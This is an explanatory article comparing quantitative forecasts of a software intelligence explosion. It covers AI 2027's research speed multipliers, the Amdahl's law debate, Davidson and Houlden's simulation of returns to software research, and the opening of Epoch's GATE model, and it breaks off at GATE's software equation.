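A human-only year is a year of work by a fixed group of people with a fixed stock of chips and no help from the new AI. Progress over the past decade came from growing inputs, as companies hired rapidly and bought far more compute. A fixed group would achieve less in a year than these growing companies did, and even less the next year as the easy ideas ran out.

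This makes 118 years sound longer than it is. If the company's human staff doubled every year, it would grow a little more slowly than OpenAI did from 2022 to 2025, on Ho and Whitfill's figures. If nobody duplicated anyone else's work, the growing staff would complete 118 years of the original staff's work in about six and a half years. The staff would then be over 80 times as large, which could hardly happen, but the comparison shows how much of the apparent compression comes from the choice of baseline.

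For the same reason, a multiplier of 25 means 25 times the pace of the same human team at the same point, with the same easy ideas already used up, not 25 times the historical rate of progress. Lifland told AXRP that dividing by the multiplier works here because it compares progress with and without the AI from the same point. As an extreme case, he described an AI that makes research a million times faster but arrives when software is almost at its limits. Progress would be very slow, although the same AI would transform research today.

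The team had made this mistake in a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. They assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software for as long as it was in use. They have since corrected the mistake, and the correction is one reason they now expect full coding automation to arrive later.

The forecast's largest numbers are easy to misread in the same way. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, AI research at the end of the scenario goes 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, making a decade of progress every day or so. That decade refers to work by a fixed human team near the end of an intelligence explosion, whereas Aschenbrenner's decade, worth five orders of magnitude, had a growing workforce and growing compute.

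### From coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the four years for the first gap from guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing important, since people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which human engineers could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that these environments would use too much compute until algorithms improved, and a 30% chance that a scientific problem, such as learning from few examples, would have to be solved first. They allow about five years for either of these. They expect years rather than decades because game-playing AI overcame several comparable obstacles in the decade or so after AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

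None of these figures were measured. Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know even how to ask people about them.

The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 has a more detailed derivation. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding itself would go about 100 times faster, so it would take almost no time. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret them and decide what to do next. The gain therefore depends on how abundant coding could make better use of the compute:

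| Effect | Estimated factor | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute quickly to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Designing more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |

The largest effect is that instant coding would let a company put all its chips into its best project for a while. Companies divide their chips among many teams partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. A team that normally has a fifth of the chips might go only 1.5 times as fast if it had all of them. With instant coding, it could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and might go five times as fast.

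The unrounded midpoints multiply to about 5.8, which is also Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate. They settle on 5 after considering factors they left out that could raise or lower the figure. For example, superhuman coders could also build better training environments, but time spent thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. They call the result a guess.

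### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland first tried to estimate the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in the same way. They started with the coder's 5 and multiplied it by further factors for better debugging, smaller experiments and so on. The largest factors were for better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. They estimated a factor of 2 to 8 from the quantity of thinking and another of 1.5 to 5 from its quality. The product of all the factors was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

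They set this aside because it felt too high, and because two survey-based estimates were close to each other and far below it. There is also some evidence that multiplying factors exaggerates the total. When researchers in one of those surveys estimated the separate gains, their answers multiplied to an average of 14, but their direct estimates of the total averaged 5. One likely reason is that the gains overlap. For example, checking an experiment for bugs and stopping a bad run early save some of the same compute.

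But Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the coder's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of multiplication. If it is too high by the same proportion, the true figure is about 2. The first gap would then take nearly nine months instead of five, which would delay the forecast without changing it much.

#### Building up from polls about compute

The second estimate first assumes that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. Since the chips run no faster, each person has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. To estimate the effect of having less compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. On Twitter, they asked people how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median of 185 answers fell between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. On Slack, they asked six AI safety researchers the same question, and the median answer was 1.18 times as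 fast. They also asked the six how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. The answers ranged from 20% to 100% of the current speed, with a median of 60%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, on the grounds that frontier researchers depend more on compute than the people in the poll. They then extended it to a thirtieth of the compute with a power law, and reported 22%. The formula actually gives

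0.4^(log 30 / log 10) ≈ 0.26

The slip barely changes the result, because 30 times 0.22 is 6.6, which they round up to 7, and 30 times 0.26 is 7.8. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters more, because without it, making everyone 30 times as fast would speed up research 14-fold. Lifland also wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 because AI doesn't need to sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7.

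The AI 2027 takeoff forecast next considers adding 30 times as many researchers. It estimates that this would make progress three times as fast, based on ways the extra labour could help, such as watching every experiment and planning each one more carefully.

These two figures give the exponents in the equation. A 7.8-fold gain from 30 times the speed means a labour weight α of 0.6. A threefold gain from 30 times as many researchers means λα is about 0.32, close to the 0.3 in the earlier examples. The multiplier is far higher than in those examples because much of the extra labour comes from greater speed, which avoids duplication, and because the AI is better than most of the people it replaces.

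To estimate that last effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. They had guessed fourfold themselves, and the median of the eight answers was 6.25. A real company already has some excellent people, so they credited the AI with half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.5. Finally, they reduced the total by roughly half because copies of one model would share blind spots. The result is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, or about 26.

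#### Asking researchers directly

The third estimate uses Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each employee, with the same abilities but working 30 times as fast, and to estimate how long the next three, ten or thirty years of ordinary progress would then take.

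The answers varied widely. One researcher thought three years of progress would take two years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. A third expected three years of progress in less than four months, but ten years of progress in three or four years. The geometric mean of the speedups, using the shortest period each researcher considered, is about 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because the question was about all AI progress, and about half of that comes from growing compute, which the copies would not speed up. They then multiply by 2.5 because the copies in the interviews were only as good as the employees they replaced. This gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

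Forethought found the five through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who already expect fairly rapid progress. Even so, most of them said the main constraint was the time and compute needed for experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not help enormously.

The estimates of 26 and 24 support each other less than their closeness suggests. Both include the factor of 2.5 from the eight friends, and without it both would be about 10. The rest of the second estimate depends heavily on a guess about parallel labour and an adjusted answer from six people.

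### Beyond the best human researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate to estimate how long people would need to build an AI far better than any human, because surveys can't measure this directly. They assume that each doubling of cumulative human research effort multiplies the value of the AI's labour by the same amount.

They suppose that by the time AI matches a median OpenBrain researcher, the research behind it amounts to ten years' work at the 2025 rate. Human researchers would need another five years to reach the superhuman AI researcher, so the total goes from 10 to 15. This is a 1.5-fold increase, or 0.58 doublings. The superintelligent researcher is by definition twice as far again, which requires two more 1.5-fold increases:

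15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the first stretch took ten years instead of five, the total would double from 10 to 20, and the next gap would require 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years.

The same numbers imply an r of about 4. Over the 0.58 doublings of effort, the AI's contribution to the pace of research rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and r is the ratio 2.3/0.58. This is the same r as in the equation, because a human-only year is a fixed amount of research and the multiplier measures the speedup in further research from better software. This value is far above Eth and Davidson's threshold of 1 and at the top of their range before they adjusted for fixed compute.

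The ten-year figure is a quick estimate, and r depends heavily on it. If a workforce has grown by 50% a year, all its past work equals only about two and a half years of work at its current size. Five more years at that size would triple the total, which gives an r of about 1.5, and the gap to the superintelligent researcher would take 60 human-only years instead of 19.

An r of 4 also doesn't fit the later rows of the forecast's table. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, cumulative effort rises from 15 to 34 years and the multiplier rises tenfold, so r is about 2.8. In the final gap it is about 1.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland do expect r to fall as software approaches its limits, but much of the drop occurs because they derived the 4 from the overall difference between the best and the median researcher, while the multiplier of 250 counts only the difference in research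 taste. The eight respondents put that difference at a factor of 3.25, and two such steps multiply to about ten. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this forecast, describes the old estimate of r as crude and adds that each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2.

For the final gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superintelligence is about 1.5 times as far from the superintelligent researcher as that researcher is from the superhuman one. The formula then gives about 80 years. The simulation uses very wide distributions and gives a median of 95 years, with an upper end of a million years that they consider too high. For the research speed multiplier, they start from a slightly shorter distance, which would mean an 18-fold increase. They reduce this to eightfold because returns should be falling,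 which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

All this assumes that research taste can go far beyond the human range, and the forecast has no data that could settle whether it can. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the ceiling is at least 1,000 times above the best people. They argue that the gains show no sign of levelling off among top researchers, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were near the limit. They speculate that a population a thousand or a million times larger would contain someone with perhaps ten times better taste, roughly the level of their superintelligent researcher. One of the interviewed researchers disagreed, saying that skill at choosing experiments has an upper limit because the results are noisy.

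Davidson and Houlden, who use a median r of 1.2 in Forethought's paper, regard the forecast as fairly aggressive. Kokotajlo and Lifland trace the disagreement to how the two sides count new capabilities. Most estimates of r measure how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old result. One could also measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match today's results, which might be vastly larger. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never play as well as the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles r to allow for new capabilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that isn't enough. Their example shows only that some methods have ceilings, and it doesn't supply a number to replace Davidson's factor of two.

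### Whether the slowest step limits the whole

Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), doubted that research could speed up so much. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If 1% of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never go more than 100 times faster, even if everything else becomes instant. A multiplier of 25 therefore requires AI to speed up more than 96% of the work, and a multiplier of 2,000 leaves at most 0.05% at the old speed. Newman pointed out that besides running experiments, people building a model collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and check for safety, and he expected some of these activities to be hard to automate.

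Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They argued that today's division of researchers' time doesn't limit the speedup, because the mix of work can change. If coding experiments took half of researchers' time and never got faster, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace. Newman accepted this for two factors that multiply each other, but doubted it would hold across many different activities. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments late, after it had become good at carrying them out. Lifland replied that research taste raises the value of the whole process and isn't tied to many separate tasks. He also expected AI's abilities to be less uneven than Newman did.

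Greenblatt made a more decisive reply, based on the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job better than the best human, including any task that would otherwise be the bottleneck, and work 30 times as fast. Suppose that, apart from speed, AI is no better than a person at 1% of the work, and that extra copies don't help with it. That 1% would still take a thirtieth of the time, so the limit on the overall speedup would be 3,000 times, not 100.

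Newman largely accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, but the forecast used the term for an AI that could do nearly everything involved in improving models.

With this reply, the difficulty comes earlier, because if the definition includes the hardest 1% of the work, AI has to master it before the multiplier of 25 applies. Newman thought this might take longer than the forecast allows. Four human-only years may be enough to teach a superhuman coder to choose experiments, but that estimate is much bolder if the AI must also match the best people at every other task that progress depends on, including those where success is hard to check. Lifland acknowledged that he had not put much effort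 into defining which activities count, and he preferred to treat data collection separately. Newman could not find a public list of everything that goes into making a new model.

The definitions also leave out compute limits. Even an AI that surpasses people at every task has to wait for its experiments to run, and Greenblatt thought the case against very large multipliers had to rest on this. He compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no compute. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times normal speed, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. AI research could come close to this only if better research taste could replace most of the compute. Greenblatt guessed that the best employees get about ten times as much out of their compute as the median ones. An AI that was ahead of the best employees by twice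 the gap between them and the median might then get 100 times as much as the best do. He still thought the forecast's multipliers were too high, but also that its estimates of how long humans alone would take were somewhat too long. Overall, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

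## Davidson and Houlden's simulation of the size and speed of the explosion

Davidson and Houlden also expect a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. In their August 2025 paper for Forethought, they hold compute constant from the day a company deploys ASARA and use the equation for software progress to simulate what happens next. They conclude that better software alone would probably (about 60%) bring at least three years of AI progress within one year, but that ten years' worth is fairly unlikely (about 20%). A year of progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, from compute and software together, so ten years' worth is about ten OOMs of effective compute, twice what Aschenbrenner forecast.

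### How the simulation works

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time, using two rules:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / doublings to the ceiling)

The first rule is that each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, so β becomes p/r.

The second rule keeps software from improving indefinitely by making r fall by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the effective limits, where more research achieves nothing. Davidson and Houlden have no evidence for this steady decline and think it could be wrong in either direction. r might drop much earlier if the remaining improvements require enormous experiments, or it might hold steady until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits. They also assume that people never slow the work down,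 for example by pausing to check that a new system is safe.

They run the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when ASARA arrives | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| OOMs to effective limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p (= λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation samples the limits uniformly across their range. It samples the other three parameters uniformly on a log scale, so r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. How often progress accelerates depends only on the distribution chosen for r. With this distribution, r starts above 1 in 58% of runs, which is the source of the paper's "probably (~60%)".

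The range for p has the least support. Its median combines a λ of 0.6, for which Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence, with an assumed α of 0.5. They draw p and r independently, so a high p comes with a high β. They defend this choice by arguing that historical evidence constrains the ratio r much more than the separate exponents.

### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The copies match the average employee rather than the best one, which makes ASARA under this definition roughly comparable to AI 2027's superhuman coder and weaker than its superhuman AI researcher.

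The definition of ASARA also determines where the simulation starts. If it described less capable AI, the explosion would begin slowly and last for years, and in reality the company would be buying more chips during that time. Much of the explosion would have happened before the simulation began if the definition required more capable AI.

At the median values, the equation gives a speed-up of 15, because 30 times the speed makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and 30 times as many copies makes it another 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. The researcher surveys from the previous section give 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden use their judgement to choose a median of 8, which is lower than all of these estimates because weaker AI systems would already have accelerated research and found some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrived.

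### From a measured r of 1.4 to a median of 1.2

The median r of 1.2 comes from making five adjustments to Epoch's historical estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. The two values are close because the adjustments largely offset each other, with r rising to 4 before it falls to 1.2.

| Adjustment | Change | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 | Historical data |
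| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements made after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 | Guess |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Guess |
| No larger scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured trends |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Follows from a guess about the limits |

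The first adjustment is needed because Davidson and Houlden, like Eth and Davidson, measure a software improvement by how many extra copies it is worth. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips, which may be worth more than doubling the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human workers suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden use 2.

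Davidson and Houlden make a surprisingly small reduction for fixed compute. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as a frontier training run, and that the number of these companies can run has never grown, because the runs grow as fast as the stock of chips. Without growth in compute, companies would therefore lose only the growth in the number of smaller experiments. But Ho and Whitfill divide their own estimates by three to account for fixed compute. Using their correction in Davidson and Houlden's calculation would leave a median r of about 0.5.

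More data supports the next reduction. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, while Epoch, which followed the field as its hardware grew, found that it halved every nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to easy ideas that become available at each new scale of hardware, an explanation Eth and Davidson had suggested. They note that OpenAI's figure might slightly understate progress on a constant amount of hardware, because the hardware needed for a fixed result shrinks over time.

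For the last step, Davidson and Houlden suppose that software is ten OOMs from its limits and will advance by three before ASARA arrives. On these assumptions, r falls by 0.17 for each OOM of progress, or by about 0.5 in total. If the limits were 20 OOMs away, r would fall by half as much, and its median would be about 1.45. The estimate of r therefore depends partly on a guess about the limits, but the simulation draws the two independently.

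An appendix to the paper estimates r by counting only the number of copies a company can run, not their capability. This gives a range of 1 to 2, which Davidson and Houlden take as a sign that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on this narrow measure. However, the appendix leaves out the reductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware scale, which would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8.

### How far software could improve

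To estimate the limits, Davidson and Houlden start with human learning. They assume a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. They suppose a company trains ASARA with 10^28 operations. If ASARA can do no more than a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's, and they allow for a gap of between two and six.

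Next they list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for a brain-sized network | 10× to 100,000× |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3× to 10× |
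| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3× to 30× |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3× to 10× |

Only the first row is based on much of a calculation. According to DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. If the same rule held for brains, training with a better balance between size and data could achieve the same performance with 4.5 OOMs less computation. The rule may not hold, because brains work very differently from language models, so the range begins at a factor of ten.

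The reasoning behind the other rows is weaker. For example, brain signals travel slowly, and each synapse can learn only from its neighbours, while an AI training algorithm can adjust a whole network at once. Removing these constraints would plausibly help, but the argument doesn't show why the gain would be 100-fold rather than 10,000-fold.

The low ends multiply to 4 OOMs and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the high estimate to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 OOMs. Forethought's companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, puts the room for software improvement at about 13 OOMs, in the upper half of this range.

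These limits concern how capable a model could become with a fixed amount of training compute. Davidson and Houlden expect much less room to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

### The median case by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume, as Eth and Davidson did, that software counted in equivalent copies has recently doubled every three months, twice as fast as training efficiency has. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after ASARA takes an eighth as long, or about 11 days.

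The median ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's simulation must be 88 doublings away, although a footnote in their paper implies 44. They treat the median ceiling of 11 OOMs as 11 years of total progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The footnote converts years into doublings at four a year. But they credit software with half of recent progress, so one year of total progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The simulation can't be using four doublings per year of total progress, because even the most distant ceiling would then be only 64 doublings away. Ten years of total progress in one year takes 80 doublings, and the simulation produces that outcome in 18% of runs.

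With r starting at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the run goes like this:

| Doubling | r | Length of the doubling | Time since ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0.4 months |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 days | 3.3 months |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 5.0 months |
| 25th | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.7 months |
| 35th | 0.74 | 16 days | 11.7 months |
| 45th | 0.60 | 43 days | 20.7 months |

There is hardly any runaway growth here. Progress accelerates for five months, from 8 times the recent pace to just under 11 times, and then slows because r has fallen below 1. Most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year and 11 times in the second.

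In the model, 35 doublings are equivalent to the company running more than 30 billion times as many copies on the same chips. Most of this increase represents smarter and faster AI, which the model converts into an equivalent number of copies.

At four doublings a year, the first year's gain is nearly nine years of software progress, or about 4.4 years of total progress. If each year of total progress multiplies effective compute by ten, that is 4.4 OOMs. Alternatively, if two doublings of software equal one doubling of training efficiency, training becomes 5.3 OOMs more efficient in the first year. This figure is higher because training efficiency that doubles every six months grows by 0.6 OOM a year, while half of a tenfold yearly gain is only 0.5 OOM. The median run therefore reaches five OOMs after 15 months by the first method, or 11 months by the second.

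Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | Doublings in the first year, lowest to highest value | Years of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, 2 to 32 | 9 to 53 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| r, 0.4 to 3.6 | 8 to 88 | 1.0 to 11 |
| OOMs to effective limits, 6 to 16 | 27 to 42 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| p, 0.15 to 0.6 | 34 to 36 | 4.3 to 4.5 |

At the highest value of r, software improves by 80 doublings in less than three months and reaches its ceiling within the year. The parameter p makes almost no difference here because r stays close to 1 for most of the year. Since p controls how quickly the doubling time changes, it would matter more at an extreme value of r.

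### Results

Across all the runs, Davidson and Houlden find these probabilities:

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. For scale, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, came three years after ChatGPT. A software intelligence explosion would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

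The probabilities are for the fastest year in each run, which may not be the first. Most runs that produce ten years of progress in a year do so in a short burst, so the four-month figure is two-thirds of the one-year figure.

The table doesn't include the case that matches Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. In these units, that is five years of total progress, or 40 doublings. With p and the ceiling held at their medians, and r and the initial speed-up varying over their ranges, software doubles 40 times in the first year in a little over 40% of cases. The forecast is therefore slightly above Davidson and Houlden's median, but well within what they consider plausible.

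A reader who experimented with the online version of the model explained the published figures in the comments on Forethought's paper. If r stayed at 1, three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up of 6. The median speed-up is 8 and the median r is 1.2, both a little higher than needed, so the probability is a little over half. Ten years of progress in one year requires two conditions. The limits must be at least 11 years of progress away, to allow for the slowdown near the ceiling, which is about 50% likely. r must also start at about 1.5 or more so that progress accelerates enough before r falls below 1, which is slightly less likely than not. The probability of meeting both conditions is roughly 20%. Davidson agreed with this account.

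The same reader found that removing the ceiling raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 60%. Keeping the ceiling but holding r constant until software reaches it gives 33%. The untested assumption that r declines in a straight line therefore nearly halves the probability, from 33% to the headline figure. Davidson suspected that the decline in r should lower the probability further. An r of 4 today is weak evidence that r will still be above 1 many OOMs later, but in the model, if r starts at 4 and the limits are 15 OOMs away, r stays above 1 for the first 11 OOMs.

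Davidson and Houlden also compared AI 2027 with their own results, measuring both in years of total progress. They estimate that AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of progress beyond ASARA, and its median forecast has that progress happening in eight months. If full superintelligence takes another four years of progress, the forecast has ten years of progress happening in 13 months. Their model gives roughly a 20% chance of going faster than that. The comparison depends on Greenblatt's guess about how much effective compute it takes to move up the ranks of human experts, and they call it very rough.

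### Retraining and a gradual start

The main simulation accounts for the time needed to train new models only in the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden therefore tried a version in which training runs must halve in length whenever the pace of progress doubles. If software previously had to double five times for the pace to double, it now has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to shorten training.

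Including retraining hardly changes the results. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% with and 17% without. The extra obstacle doesn't reduce either figure because the length of training runs can adjust in both directions. When progress slows, the company can let training runs get longer again and put the savings into better models, so the slowdown is gentler too.

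The second version starts with today's AI, which speeds up software progress by 10%, and increases this boost to its full value over five years. Davidson and Houlden start this version with a median r of 1.7 instead of 1.2 and place the limits three orders of magnitude further away, because the software progress needed to reach ASARA has not yet happened.

| Total AI progress | Main version, one year | Gradual start, one year | Main version, four months | Gradual start, four months |
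|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 59% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 32% | 12% | 24% |

The chance of ten years of AI progress in one year almost doubles in the gradual version, although a gradual start should make the explosion less dramatic by using up easy improvements early. Davidson explained in the comments that the new values of r and the limits have a larger effect than the change in the model, and that with the old values the gradual version is slower.

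Part of the increase comes from an inconsistency between the two versions. In the main version, three OOMs of progress reduce r from 1.7 to 1.2. In the gradual version, r falls in proportion to a median distance of 14 OOMs instead of 10, so the same progress reduces it only to about 1.3. The range for r also starts higher, which raises the share of runs with r above 1 from 58% to 74%. The two versions treat the same history differently, and the gap between their results is a better guide to the model's precision than the percentages themselves.

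### Objections to the limits and to the units

The limits drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter on Forethought's paper read it twice and found no argument for the chosen ranges. The commenter asked why, if better data might make learning 300 times as efficient, it couldn't make it 3,000 or three million times as efficient, and worried that 40 pages with equations and a simulation would lead readers to overestimate the evidence.

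Davidson replied that the model is very simple and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. He pointed out that the paper is presented as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. But he conceded that some of the estimated gains were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and that these were particularly untrustworthy. He added warnings to the paper and removed the word "exactly" from its description of how big the explosion would be. He still thought the list contained some information, since the people he asked might have been unable to think of any large improvements beyond the brain.

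Another commenter thought the upper end was too low. The original version of the paper had incorrectly added up the high estimates as 12 OOMs instead of 14, and the commenter thought 14 could be reasonable for arbitrarily advanced technology, citing the fall in transistor costs of about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started from a much worse position than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that the physical limit on energy use leaves about six OOMs of improvement beyond the brain, though this limit applies to hardware and is weak evidence about learning algorithms.

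The paper also argued for caution because Epoch had never found a gain in training efficiency much larger than two orders of magnitude. The commenter pointed out that Epoch measured how much less compute a company would need to reproduce an old result, where Davidson and Houlden expect less room for improvement. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument.

He then reran the model with the top of the range raised by six OOMs. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for the most extreme outcomes, but much less for five OOMs in a year, which even the nearest ceiling in the range would allow.

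A commenter also objected to the conversion of intelligence into copies, arguing, much as Chan and colleagues did, that no number of ordinary researchers might equal one superhuman researcher, who would easily find ideas that nobody before could have had. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would come from smarter AI. He explained that the model starts with how much a small increase in ability helps today, converts that into extra copies, and assumes that each further increase helps by the same percentage. It also assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit, which would be absurd for literal copies. He hoped that these two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out.

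He also checked the conversion against other evidence. His median values imply that training with ten times the effective compute makes research four times as fast. He got only 2.2 times when he combined AI 2027's survey of the gap between median and top researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of the effective compute needed to close it. A commenter thought a factor of four was still within the range of uncertainty. Davidson added that the difference between the two figures would shrink further because Greenblatt seemed to assume that some of the compute would go towards more copies and faster thinking. Taken at face value, though, the 2.2 figure would reduce the first adjustment to r from a factor of 2 to about 1.1, and the median r to about 0.7.

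The model counts data as part of software, so it assumes that automated researchers can keep improving data as fast as they improve algorithms. A commenter objected that much recent progress came from having enough compute to use text that already existed on the internet, and that automated researchers cannot find another supply of text like it. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. The AI would have to create its own training tasks and examples. He thought this might turn out well, because internet text is poorly suited to teaching practical skills, but the model cannot represent either outcome.

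The simulation assumes fixed compute, so its results are too low if the company keeps buying chips. Davidson estimated that continued compute growth would directly add about half a year's worth of total progress to each year, and perhaps a full year's worth once its effect on software research was included. More chips could make an explosion two or three times as fast while it lasted, but he expected it to end at about the same point, because r would fall below 1 after roughly the same amount of progress.

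## Epoch AI's GATE model, where money drives software research

Davidson treats chip purchases as a correction to a software explosion. In Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), released in March 2025, money spent on chips and research drives all AI progress. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built the model to study how the world economy would change if AI gradually took over human work and a planner chose how much to invest in AI. They did not design it to test for a software intelligence explosion, but its equation for software progress is almost the same as Forethought's. The main difference is that the research input is dollars, not labour. At the default settings, software can never improve by five orders of magnitude, even though the world economy soon grows by more than 20% a year.

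### From investment to output

The AI development module, one of three in GATE, turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better software. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only as the planner buys new chips. Chips cost more when the planner buys them quickly. At the default settings, adding as much computing power in one year as the world already has costs ten times the normal price of the chips, and adding twice as much costs 39 times the normal price.

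The automation module converts effective compute into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. In its documentation, Epoch AI puts full automation at a training run of 10^36.5 effective operations, nearly 11 OOMs beyond the largest run at the start of 2025. The automated share starts at about 10%, begins to rise at about 10^30.6 operations, and then grows by about 15 percentage points with each further OOM. Using more compute per task when running a model can substitute for up to 2.5 OOMs of training. The planner uses the remaining compute to run "digital workers", copies of the AI that replace people perfectly at any task it has learned.

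The production module combines digital workers, people and ordinary capital into world output. Tasks are complements, so the ones that still need people limit total output. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantities while capital stayed fixed, output would only double. Even if the displaced workers all moved to the other half, it would only roughly triple.

Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training and running AI. It knows the future perfectly and maximises the discounted welfare of a representative household. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the extra output in AI, creating a feedback loop.

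### The software equation

With S for software efficiency and I for yearly spending on software research, the equation is

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ · Λ(S)

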